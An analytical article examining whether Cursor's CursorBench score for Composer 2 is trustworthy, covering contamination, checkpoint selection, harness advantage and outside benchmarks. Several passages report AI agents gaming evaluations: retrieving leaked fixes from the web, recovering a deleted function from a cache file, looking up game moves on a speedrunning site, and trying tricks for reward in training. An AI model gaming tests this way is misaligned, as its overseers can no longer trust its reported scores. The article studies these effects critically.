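SWE-bench Pro has other problems. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Its AI-assisted review flagged 27.4% of the tasks, including 4.1% whose tests were too easy to pass. If that review is right, Opus 4.8 could have scored at most 76.7% by solving every sound task and every task with easy tests. At least 10 points of its 87.1% must then have come from tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions. A copied fix can easily pass the tests for such tasks. The strict score of 73.0% is below the 76.7% maximum, so it doesn't require any successes on them.

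### What the audit implies for Composer 2's 73.7

Cursor did not include Composer 2 in the audit, so subtracting the 7.5 points that Composer 2.5 lost is not a valid way to correct Composer 2's score of 73.7.

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 may have behaved quite differently. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on many artificial tasks, such as restoring a feature that another agent had deleted, and reports that the model became increasingly good at finding workarounds. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. Anthropic's models also retrieved more answers with each release. At max effort, the drop on SWE-bench Multilingual was 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. If Cursor's models followed the same pattern, Composer 2 would have lost fewer points than Composer 2.5.

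But there is no good reason to assume the drop would be zero. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes notice they are in a fake environment during training and try tricks to get a better reward. The routes to leaked answers were probably open in March too, because GPT-5.4 scored 76.8 in Cursor's March table, exactly its high-effort score in the standard harness in June and 3.5 points above its strict score. The match is also further evidence that the March table shows GPT-5.4 at high effort.

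The prompt may have limited leakage, because Cursor gave Composer 2 only the issue and a short request to solve it, with no reported instruction to keep going. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a system that controls internet access from the machines Cursor used for training. Cursor doesn't say whether that system blocked sites with known fixes, or whether Cursor used it for SWE-bench Multilingual.

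The uncertainty matters most for close comparisons. Composer 2 scored 2.1 points below Opus 4.6 in March. If Composer 2's score fell as little as Opus 4.6's did, that gap would hardly change, but if it fell as much as Composer 2.5's did, the gap would grow to about 9 points. Composer 2's 7.8-point lead over Composer 1.5 could almost disappear if Composer 2 had looked up answers and Composer 1.5 had not. These are hypothetical examples, not estimates of what happened.

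Terminal-Bench 2.0 is less exposed to leaked answers because its tasks don't come directly from fixes in public projects, but agents have looked for answers on its tasks too. Adams and colleagues cite a GPT-5.4 run in which the agent was supposed to extract the moves of a text adventure game from a video but searched a speedrunning site for them instead. Nobody has measured how much this kind of search contributed to Composer 2's score of 61.7.

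### The Grok 4.5 disclosure

The fixes for private tasks aren't online, so agents have almost no chance of finding them on the web. Jain gives this as one reason Cursor prefers benchmarks like CursorBench, where agents can keep the internet access they would have in real work. A private project's saved history can still contain the fix, however. Cursor says it sets each codebase to its state before the fix, but doesn't say whether it removes the later history.

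In the technical report, the Cursor Research Team says that CursorBench's private tasks allow for "completely avoiding train-set contamination". Jain, also writing for Cursor, says only that using internal code "reduces the risk" that models have seen the tasks. Jain's claim is safer, because keeping the code private stops other companies from training on it, but Cursor could still do so.

The training data for Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase. Cursor disclosed this in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* and said that it gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though "the exact impact is unclear".

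SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor was still independent when it released Composer 2 in March, and it says its partnership with SpaceXAI began in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

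Cursor left Grok 4.5's CursorBench score out of the launch post and said it had removed the data for future models. It did list the model on the version 3.2 leaderboard, with an asterisk and an explanation. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% at high effort, level with Opus 5 at high effort, and cost $1.51 per task, compared with $3.91 for Opus 5.

If Cursor took the snapshot of the codebase after an engineer had fixed a bug, it contained the reference solution. The model could still have learned from an earlier snapshot where things are in the code and how the parts fit together, which is much of the work in a large project. Cursor hasn't given the snapshot's date or said how many tasks it affected.

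Later scores don't show how large the advantage was either. On version 3.2, Grok 4.5 at high effort was 0.5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort. On version 4.1, which includes new and longer tasks, Grok 4.6 at high effort was 0.4 points ahead of the same GPT model. The leaked code may have made little difference, or Grok 4.6 may have improved enough to make up for losing it. By December 2026, Cursor's leaderboard no longer included Grok 4.5 or the explanation.

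### Cursor's own code and Composer 2

There is no evidence that Composer 2 trained on Cursor's internal codebase. According to the technical report, the Cursor Research Team used the code to measure progress during continued pretraining by regularly testing how well the model could predict it. The model's errors fell steadily. The team had also used the code to compare possible base models, and called it an "uncontaminated source" for that purpose.

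Those uses suggest that Cursor kept the code out of training, because a model that has trained on a text predicts it unusually well, which would make the text a poor measure of general progress. But the team doesn't list the contents of its training data or describe how it checked for Cursor's own code. When it calls the codebase uncontaminated, it is referring to the base models before Cursor trained them.

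The Grok 4.5 disclosure doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns one later model, and Cursor put no asterisk next to Composer 2.5 on the same leaderboard. It does show that Cursor's private code could end up in training by accident, and that Cursor was willing to disclose this when it found out. The claim that CursorBench completely avoids contamination is therefore plausible for Composer 2, but it depends on trusting Cursor's own account.

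A leak on CursorBench would also distort the ranking more than a leak on a public benchmark. Every company can train on public code, so contamination there may raise many models' scores, though not equally. Training on Cursor's private code would mainly help Cursor's own models. Cursor tested Composer 2 on CursorBench throughout training, but that is a separate issue, because testing a model on a task doesn't put the answer in its training data.

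Cursor could check Composer 2 for contamination without publishing any tasks. It could compare the model's results on tasks whose fixes were written before its training data ended with its results on tasks fixed later, and run Opus 4.6 on both groups to allow for differences in difficulty. If Composer 2 led only on the older tasks, contamination would be a likely explanation.

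## Weighing a benchmark built by the company that sells the model

Cursor wrote the CursorBench tasks, ran the test, graded the results and sells Composer 2, the model that came second. Cursor's criticisms of public benchmarks are mostly sound, but they don't show that CursorBench compares Composer 2 fairly with other companies' models. Composer 2 probably had an advantage on Cursor's own test, though the size of that advantage is unknown. For a developer who works in Cursor, part of it is a real benefit.

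### Cursor's case against public benchmarks

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives four reasons why public benchmark scores are a poor guide to a model's usefulness. The tasks don't match developers' work, the prompts specify too much, the answers leak into training data, and the grading checks only whether the code works.

The complaint about tasks is fair. SWE-bench and its variants consist mainly of isolated bug fixes, and only 26 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are in software engineering. But CursorBench draws on a narrow range of work too. Both example tasks that Cursor has published come from running AI services, one about retrying a scoring job and the other about garbled chat responses. Someone who maintains payroll software may find a SWE-bench bug closer to their work than either of these.

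When a benchmark's tasks are public, developers can check whether they resemble their own work. Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, looked through DeepSWE, a public set of 113 coding tasks, and found only one that vaguely resembled Luu's own recent work. GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.8 on 57 tasks and lost on 22, a difference of about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. Luu still considered the overall score meaningless for personal use.

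The complaint about prompts is well supported. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) reproduces a SWE-bench Pro task that asks for Google Books as a new data source in a library catalog. The 6,008-character prompt lists the files to change and the functions to create, including one that must be called `stage_from_google_books`, presumably because the hidden tests call it by that name. An agent that follows the list has few design decisions left to make. According to OpenAI, the problem arises because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions unless the prompt specifies the necessary details.

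Cognition also objected to detailed prompts and made FrontierCode's prompts about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. All these companies had their own benchmarks to promote, but the example from the library catalog is easy to verify. Short prompts also allow tasks that a precise specification would spoil. Anthropic describes a later CursorBench task in which the user blames the wrong module and the model has to decide whether to challenge that. But open-ended tasks usually need an AI grader, and Cursor hasn't published its grader's error rate.

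Leaked answers on public benchmarks are well documented, including in Cursor's own audit. They are a good reason to discount public scores, but they don't show that a CursorBench score is accurate.

The complaint about grading is true of SWE-bench, but it gives little support to the score of 61.3, which probably also measures only correctness. Heloir Yan credits Cursor with plotting correctness against the number of tokens a model uses, which no public coding benchmark did at the time, according to the article. That was a useful addition, and DeepSWE's leaderboard now plots scores against cost.

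### Whether CursorBench separates models better

Cursor's main example of a benchmark that fails to separate models is SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 74.9%. The difference is eight tasks out of 500, or about 0.6 standard errors if the results are independent, which is too small to rank the two models. Cursor says in its technical report that such close scores are out of line with results on broader tests "like Terminal-Bench". That comparison is slightly odd, because Cursor criticizes Terminal-Bench in the same list for its abstract puzzles.

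The report's results table includes neither Haiku 4.5 nor GPT-5. Jain shows the separation between models only as a chart, without a table of the numbers. The ten models in the March results table do allow a rough check:

| | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score minus worst, all ten models | 27.9 | 19.9 | 26.5 |
| Best minus worst, top four on CursorBench | 5.7 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
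| Opus 4.6 minus Opus 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

*These are the scores before the slash in Cursor's table.*

CursorBench does spread the models out more than SWE-bench Multilingual does. It spreads all ten models only slightly more than Terminal-Bench does, and the top four no more, although refused tasks and the mix of harnesses make the Terminal-Bench figures harder to interpret.

A wide spread in scores is useful only if it's large compared with the random error. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks, the 19.9-point range is about 7.5 times the standard error of a typical score. With its 27.9-point range, CursorBench would need about 180 tasks to match that ratio, assuming one attempt at each task. It may well have that many, but Cursor hasn't published the number.

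Random error can create a spread where no real difference exists. If ten equally good models each had a 50% chance of solving any task on a 25-task test, each score would have a standard error of 10 points, and the best and worst scores would differ by about 31 points on average. That is more than the whole range on CursorBench. A wide spread therefore isn't enough to make a test good, although CursorBench's largest gaps are very unlikely to be luck unless it has that few tasks.

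CursorBench could also separate models partly by how well they know Cursor's tools. A programming test with all its instructions in Dutch would separate models very well, but partly by how much Dutch they had learned. More tasks or runs wouldn't fix this, because differences in the models' Dutch would affect their scores every time.

Heloir Yan argues that separation is a sign of a valid test when developers also experience the models as different. That's right, but the argument then depends on independent evidence about what developers experience. Cursor's evidence for that comes from its online evaluation.

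### What Cursor published about online evaluation

Cursor's most important claim about CursorBench is that its rankings track online evaluation more closely than public benchmarks do. A score that predicts how well a model works for thousands of developers is useful even if the tasks are private and the grader is imperfect. Public benchmarks rarely offer such evidence because their maintainers don't have a product with users to observe.

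The published support is one chart and a short description. According to Jain, Cursor tracks "a set of high-level proxies of agent outcomes", covering both interaction and output quality, and looks for consistent movement across them. Jain doesn't name the proxies, which could include how much of an agent's code developers keep or how often they have to ask again. The post also doesn't give the number of users, the weights used to combine the proxies, or a correlation with CursorBench scores.

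*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* estimates the scores from the chart. Its CursorBench figures for GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 match Cursor's table, but those for Opus 4.5, Composer 1.5 and GLM-5 are off by 1.7, 3.8 and 6.6 points. The article also treats lower online scores as better, which would give Haiku 4.5 the best online result of the four models it lists, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and contradict Cursor's claim. It is more likely that the article misread the chart. Either way, outsiders can't use the chart to check the claim.

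The results also depend on how Cursor assigned models to users. Jain describes a controlled experiment in which Cursor removed its semantic search tool to see where that made a difference, but doesn't say whether the comparison between models came from controlled experiments too. If users chose their own models, the results could mislead, a problem that random assignment would remove. Suppose a strong model solves 50% of hard jobs and 90% of easy ones, and a weaker model solves 40% and 80%. If 80% of the strong model's jobs are hard and 80% of the weaker model's are easy, the strong model succeeds 58% of the time and the weaker one 72%.

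CursorBench may also agree with online results partly because it was designed to. Anthropic reports that Cursor created the benchmark after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to models. Repeatedly revising a test to match user experience should bring the two into agreement. There is nothing wrong with that, but a stronger check would be to record each new model's CursorBench score before users get the model, then see whether the scores predicted the online results.

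The March table suggests that CursorBench doesn't rank models very differently from the public tests anyway:

| Model | Rank on CursorBench | Rank on SWE-bench Multilingual | Rank on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Composer 1.5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
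| GLM-5 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Composer 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. CursorBench's rank correlation is 0.87 with SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.88 with Terminal-Bench. If one of these tests tracks online results well, the others probably do too, at least for broad differences between models. CursorBench could still be better at ordering models with similar scores, but random error also matters most for those models.

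Cursor's online metrics come from its own users in its own harness. Agreement between these metrics and CursorBench scores is good evidence that the benchmark measures how well a model works in Cursor, but much weaker evidence about how the model would work elsewhere.

### How Composer 2 could gain an advantage without cheating

The three Composer models are the only ones in the table that rank higher on CursorBench than on either public benchmark. Some of the differences in score are small. Composer 1.5 beats GLM-5 by only 1.5 points on CursorBench and trails it by 1.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. This pattern would appear if CursorBench favored Cursor's own models, but it would also appear if Cursor had made its models better at the work developers do.

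Composer 2 may have an advantage on CursorBench because Cursor trained it in the same harness it uses for the test. According to the technical report, Cursor ran a copy of its product's server software during training so that the model could use the full set of tools. When the model began to use only the terminal, Cursor could add a reward to discourage that, and it penalized the model for making to-do lists and leaving items unfinished. Another company's model has not had this training, so it may be just as good at programming but waste steps on an unfamiliar search tool.

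This kind of skill already mattered for the first Composer. According to notes on a 2025 talk from AI Engineer, a conference series, early prototypes were fast but not good enough for daily use, so Cursor built a benchmark around its own code and aimed for a model that its developers would choose every day. Calling several tools at once and using semantic search effectively helped it reach that goal.

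Cursor's training tasks also resembled the test tasks. Cursor chose a mix of training problems that reflected the most common uses of its product, and CursorBench comes from its engineers' use of the same product. The technical report calls minimizing the mismatch between training and real use a "core tenet". Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, which makes it harder for the model to memorize tasks. But the model could still learn what Cursor users tend to mean by a short request, or how large a change they usually expect. The coding ability that CursorBench measures is real, but the model would probably do slightly worse on tasks from outside Cursor.

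The third source is Cursor's use of CursorBench to guide development. Rush writes that Cursor uses it "throughout training and evaluation to keep the model aligned with real problems". The technical report includes a graph of performance on CursorBench tasks and a separate held-out set during reinforcement learning. In a post on training Composer with data from live use, Cursor says it runs each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) against tests that include CursorBench and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can repeat it several times a day.

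If Cursor tries two reward schemes and keeps the one with the higher CursorBench score, some information about the test has influenced the model. This doesn't require training on a CursorBench task or seeing a reference solution. Other companies presumably make similar decisions using SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which are available to everyone, but only Cursor can do so with CursorBench.

### An example of selection

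Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint makes a model look better than it is, even if every measurement is honest. Suppose Cursor had ten equally good checkpoints and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Some would score too high and others too low. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would look

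1.54 × 2 = 3.1 points

too good. The effect grows slowly with the number of checkpoints:

| Equally good checkpoints | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

This example is hypothetical. It happens to give the same number as Composer 2's lead over Opus 4.6, but Cursor hasn't said how many checkpoints it compared, how much their scores varied by chance, or whether it used CursorBench to choose which one to release.

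In practice, checkpoints differ in quality, which reduces the overstatement. If their true abilities had a standard deviation of 4 points and the random error stayed at 2, the best-scoring checkpoint would on average score about 1.4 points above its true ability, which would itself be about 5.5 points above that of the average checkpoint. Selecting by score is therefore a sensible way to develop a model, but the selected checkpoint's score tends to overstate its quality.

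Repeated runs remove only part of the random error, so Cursor would need new tasks to measure the chosen checkpoint fairly. If Cursor chose the checkpoint using only the held-out set in the technical report and then measured it on CursorBench, this kind of selection would not have inflated the score of 61.3. The report doesn't describe how Cursor made the choice.

### Cursor's incentives

Cursor has reasons to be fair to its competitors. It sells access to their models, and a developer who doubts a ranking can try the same request with another model in the same editor. Cursor also needs accurate measurements to improve its own models.

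Cursor's published results are consistent with this. In March, Cursor placed GPT-5.4 above Composer 2. In its June audit, it reported that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, and said it didn't treat the standard score as reliable for Composer. Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.0 later listed Composer 2.5 in 73rd place out of 81 entries, with a score of 27.7%.

These results count in Cursor's favor, but none hurt it much. Second place at a much lower price suited the way Cursor was marketing Composer 2. The audit strengthened its case for private benchmarks, and Composer 2.5 was no longer its newest model when version 4.0 came out. Cursor also has a financial reason to prefer its own models, since it has to pay other companies when customers use theirs. A company can report every score accurately and still have an advantage because its test happens to suit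 its own model.

Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because Cursor supports every major frontier model alongside its own. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Cursor is one of Anthropic's customers, and the description appears on a page promoting Claude Fable 5, which had just set a CursorBench record of 72.9%. Epoch AI has no such interest, but it copies its CursorBench data from Cursor's leaderboard, so its scores don't independently confirm Cursor's.

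The argument for neutrality has become weaker since March. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX and develops Grok models with it. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. It cited its experience of Elon Musk's companies breaking contracts and did not mention CursorBench. By December OpenAI had released GPT-6 models, but the newest OpenAI model on the Cursor leaderboard was GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no sign that Cursor favors its owner's models in the ranking, where the best Grok entry was 22nd of 53, almost 17 points behind the leader.

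How much the home advantage matters depends on where the reader plans to use the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that training a model inside its harness gives users the strengths of both the model and the harness. Skill with Cursor's tools saves time for someone who works in Cursor, so it belongs in the score. Experience with similar tasks also helps if their requests resemble those of Cursor's engineers. Both matter less to someone who plans to use a model in another harness. A score inflated by selection helps neither reader, because the extra points don't reflect better performance on their work.

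### What other companies let outsiders inspect

Cursor isn't the only company that tests models on a benchmark it built. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI, released Senior SWE-Bench the same month. Both have published more about their tests than Cursor has:

| | CursorBench | FrontierCode | Senior SWE-Bench |
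|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Private, with two examples | Private, with one example | Public |
| Number of tasks | Not published | 150 | Open to anyone to count |
| Runs per model and effort level | "Multiple passes" | 5 | 1 |
| Grading | General description | Methods and the types of criteria | Pass thresholds for each criterion |
| Who can run it | Cursor | Cognition, which is opening it to model makers | Anyone |

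FrontierCode shows how much a company can reveal while keeping its tasks private. Cognition explains which checks use ordinary tests, which use a language model, and which failures are serious enough to reject a solution. In its example task, the model has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ project. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Some developers would call that too strict, and they can dispute the rule because Cognition published it.

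Cognition also checked for grading errors in both directions by having its task writers try to pass with deliberately bad solutions and write good solutions that differed from their own. Based on its own analysis, Cognition reports 81% fewer misclassifications than on SWE-bench Pro. Its headline figures have a small selection effect because it reports each model at whichever effort level scored best.

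Snorkel AI went further and published its dataset on GitHub. A solution counts as a "tasteful solve" only if it passes the behavioral tests and meets several limits, including being less than twice as long as the reference. Every model on its leaderboard runs in the same simple harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, so no company has the advantage of its own tools.

This openness let Luu find serious problems. Luu regraded the same solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ten times with the original grading model, Sonnet 4.6, and the new verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, the number of tasteful solves fell by more than half for both models. In one task, the reference solution replaced a single line. Opus 4.7 wrote what looked to Luu like equivalent code spread over several lines, and failed because the code was too long.

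CursorBench's grader could be much more consistent than Senior SWE-Bench's, where most of the instability came from one criterion that compared solutions for taste. Judging whether code works is easier than judging taste. But nobody outside Cursor can repeat Luu's experiment on CursorBench, and Senior SWE-Bench looks worse partly because people were able to examine it.

Outsiders can sometimes repair a public benchmark too. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) describes a check on FeatBench, a benchmark for adding features to software, in which only 37.3% of the human-written reference solutions initially passed. Fixing faults in the harness and software environments raised that to 99.8%, while keeping more than 99% of the original tasks and tests. Cursor has good reason to keep its tasks private, but that makes the other details more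 important.

### What Cursor could publish

Cursor could let outsiders check much of a CursorBench score without releasing its private code:

- It could give the number of tasks, the number of passes and a paired margin of error for each comparison.
- It could report how often the grader accepts the reference solutions, how often it changes its verdict on the same solution, and how often it agrees with experienced engineers, with separate figures for each company's models.
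- It could state how many checkpoints it scored on CursorBench before choosing one, and report the final model's score on tasks that it had kept out of development. A much lower score on those tasks, allowing for their difficulty, would suggest that the choice had inflated the original result.
- It could run Composer 2 and its competitors on the same tasks in a harness that none of their makers designed.
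- It could name its online metrics, publish the numbers behind the chart and say whether it assigned models to users at random.
- It could publish tasks that it has retired, with sensitive details removed as in its two existing examples. Developers could then judge whether the work resembles their own.

An outside tester could check most of the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The tester would choose a random sample of private tasks, run the models, have engineers grade some of the solutions without knowing which model wrote them, and publish the results even if they were unfavorable to Cursor.

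## Checking the score against later task sets and outside tests

Composer 2 scored 52.2% on CursorBench 3.1, down from 61.3% on version 3, and Cursor's later leaderboards don't include the model. In outside tests, it did about as well as some of its March rivals on some tasks and clearly worse on others. One outside tester came close to reproducing Composer 2's Terminal-Bench score, but nobody outside Cursor can rerun CursorBench.

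### How CursorBench changed after March

Cursor went through four more versions of the benchmark in 2026. The changelog on Cursor's leaderboard lists what changed in each:

| Version | In use by | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | March | First set of edits, refactoring and bug fixes |
| 3.1 | 18 May | Added codebase understanding, bug finding, planning and code review; improved grading criteria for some edits |
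| 3.2 | 28 July | Added instruction following and advanced tool use |
| 4.0 | 10 September | Added long tasks, including investigations, managing jobs and keeping to a design |
| 4.1 | 1 December | Changed the instruction-following tasks; gave agents more time |

The dates come from saved copies of the leaderboard and two outside reports, so Cursor may have introduced some versions earlier. Digital Applied's *CursorBench v3.1* (2026) described version 3.1 on the day Cursor released Composer 2.5, and LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) recorded version 4.0 from 10 September to 16 November. Copies of the leaderboard at different web addresses show different versions, so it's worth checking the version number before comparing two scores.

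CursorBench's version numbers make some changes look smaller than they were. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering rule, new tasks or different time and memory limits require a new first digit, because every model has to run again. A change to the second digit means only the grading changed, so the maintainers can regrade the old runs. By that rule, CursorBench 3.1, 3.2 and 4.1 would all have needed a new first digit.

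Even the modest changes in version 4.1 moved some scores by several points. Compared with version 4.0, Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort lost 4.9 points, while Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at extra-high effort each gained 3.6. Fable 5.2 at max effort gained 1.3 points. Its average cost per task rose from $32.79 to $48.11, probably in part because it had more time to work.

Cursor's harness changes too. According to LLMReference, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2 notes that Cursor credits part of that model's score to better prompts and harness improvements. Scores that Cursor measured months apart on the same version may therefore come from different harnesses.

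### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 on version 3.1

Only two models from the March table appear on the version 3.1 leaderboard that Cursor (2026) had online in June. They are Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, the model it started from:

| Model | Version 3 | Version 3.1 | Change in points | Change in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | −9.1 | −15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 31.9 | −4.1 | −11% |

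Composer 2's lead over Kimi K2.5 fell from 25.3 points to 20.3. That is still a large lead, so the benefit of Cursor's training wasn't limited to the edits and bug fixes in version 3. The leaderboard doesn't include Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3 Codex, so it can't show whether Composer 2 kept its place among them.

New tasks are the most obvious explanation for the lower scores, and Cursor labels version 3.1 "harder tasks" on its Composer page. How much harder the new tasks would have to be depends on their share of the total. If half the tasks were new and both models did as well as before on the old ones, Composer 2 would have scored 43.1% on the new tasks and Kimi K2.5 27.8%. If only a quarter were new, the figures would be 24.9% and 19.6%. Both shares are plausible, and Cursor hasn't said how many tasks it added.

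The new grading criteria could also have lowered the scores. If the old grader accepted some broken edits that the new one rejected, both models would have lost points without any task becoming harder. But "improved" grading can instead mean accepting good solutions that the old grader rejected, which would have raised the scores and hidden some of the effect of harder tasks.

Chance could account for the difference between the two falls. Composer 2's lead shrank by 5.0 points, and if each version had 200 tasks, with none shared, the standard error of that change would be about 4.9 points. Shared tasks would reduce the standard error, but their number is also unknown.

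Composer 2's March score may also have been slightly inflated because Cursor had used the benchmark during development. New tasks would remove some of that advantage, which would explain why Composer 2's score fell further than Kimi K2.5's. But it could also have fallen further because Composer 2's training had helped less with planning and code review than with editing.

Scores from two models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because each explanation could produce the same four scores. Results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on version 3.1 would help. If their scores also fell by about 9 points, harder tasks or stricter grading would be the likely cause. If their scores hardly fell, the March score probably overstated Composer 2's ability. Cursor could also report separate scores for the old and new tasks.

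Composer 2's cost advantage held up better than its score on version 3.1. It ranked 19th of 28 entries but cost $0.56 per task. Opus 4.7 at medium effort scored almost the same (52.7%) and cost $2.93 per task. The only cheaper entry was Composer 2.5, which cost one cent less and scored 11 points higher.

### Composer 2.5 on versions 3.1 to 4.0

Composer 2.5's score fell from 63.2% on version 3.1 to 27.7% on version 4.0. The model was the same, so the fall mostly reflects harder tasks. Its place on each leaderboard is more informative:

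| Version | Date of copy | Composer 2.5 | Leader | Gap in points | Place | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | June | 63.2 | Fable 5 Max, 72.9 | 9.7 | 9th of 28 | $0.55 |
| 3.2 | July | 56.1 | Fable 5 Max, 70.5 | 14.4 | 34th of 53 | $0.44 |
| 4.0 | November | 27.7 | Opus 5.5 Max, 57.8 | 30.1 | 73rd of 81 | $0.68 |

When Composer 2.5 came out in May, it scored 1.6 points below Opus 4.7 at max effort. By June, it trailed the new leader, Anthropic's Fable 5, by 9.7 points on the same tasks.

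Much of the later fall in rank also came from newer models. Cursor's July leaderboard for version 3.2 and its November leaderboard for version 4.0 have 26 entries in common. Composer 2.5 lost 28.4 points between the two, while the other 25 entries lost an average of 24.7. Among those 26 entries, it fell from 18th place to 20th. On Cursor's full October leaderboard, it was 69th of 77. By November it had dropped four places with the same score, when four DeepSeek entries appeared above it.

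The move from CursorBench 3.1 to 3.2 raises more doubt about the original score. Of the 16 entries on both versions, Composer 2.5 lost the most, falling 7.1 points and dropping from eighth to joint 11th. The others lost 2.8 points on average. Composer 2.5 may have been weak at the new instruction-following and tool-use tasks, or its score on version 3.1 may have been somewhat inflated. But GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort lost 5.9 points, so a model can fall by about this much even when its developer didn't make the benchmark.

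Composer 2.5 had also lost its price advantage by version 4.0, where 11 entries cost less and scored higher. One of them, Haiku 5.5 at low effort, scored 30.9% for $0.08 per task.

Composer 2 is not on the leaderboard for version 3.2, 4.0 or 4.1. Composer 2.5's results are only indirect evidence about Composer 2, since the two models share a base but were trained differently.

### SWE-rebench

SWE-rebench, a public benchmark that regularly collects new problems from open-source projects, tested Composer 2 in April 2026. It used 57 problems from February, taken from 46 code repositories. SWE-rebench (2026) reports the share each model solved, averaged over repeated runs:

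| Model | Harness | Solved (%) | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-rebench's own | 65.3 | $1.12 |
| GPT-5.4 medium | SWE-rebench's own | 62.8 | $0.63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | SWE-rebench's own | 58.5 | $0.21 |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.4 | $4.91 |
| GPT-5.4 medium | Codex | 58.3 | $0.61 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | SWE-rebench's own | 58.2 | $0.40 |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | 58.0 | $0.25 |

Composer 2 came 20th of 34 entries on SWE-rebench, just behind Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. This is only weak evidence that Cursor's training added nothing on these problems, because Composer 2 ran in Cursor's harness and Kimi K2.5 in SWE-rebench's, and the harness seems to have affected scores a lot. Opus 4.6 scored 6.9 points lower in Claude Code than in SWE-rebench's harness, and GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 points lower in Codex.

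SWE-rebench gives a likely reason. Products such as Claude Code and Codex are designed for use with a developer present, so they sometimes ask a question or wait for confirmation. In an automated test nobody answers, and the run can end without changing the code. If Cursor lost a similar number of points this way, which nobody has tested, Composer 2 would have scored between 62 and 65 in SWE-rebench's harness, ahead of Kimi K2.5 and close to GPT-5.4.

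As finished products, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex performed about equally, and Cursor was by far the cheapest. That supports Cursor's claim that Composer 2 belonged in the leading group at a low price, but 57 problems are too few to establish any particular order. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.69 points for Composer 2's score, which probably covers only variation between runs. The choice of problems adds a standard error of about 6.5 points. Even the 7.3-point gap between Composer 2 and Opus 4.6 is only about four problems.

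Leaked answers could have raised Composer 2's score a little. The February problems are older than the model, which came out on 19 March, and SWE-rebench treats such results as possibly contaminated. SWE-rebench switched off web search for Claude Code and Codex, but the command it published for Cursor has no setting that does this.

### Artificial Analysis and the Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis compared Composer 2 with other models in the same harness, Cursor's command-line agent (Cursor CLI). Its Coding Agent Index averages three benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines each row as an "agent variant", meaning a harness and a model at a particular setting, so the table doesn't rank models alone.

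The first version of the index, in May, combined a set of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which asks questions about how a codebase works. By version 1.3, in July, DeepSWE had replaced the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The version 1.0 column below comes from Amplifying's *Cursor*, which copied the scores on 9 June. The rest comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCursor CLI*:

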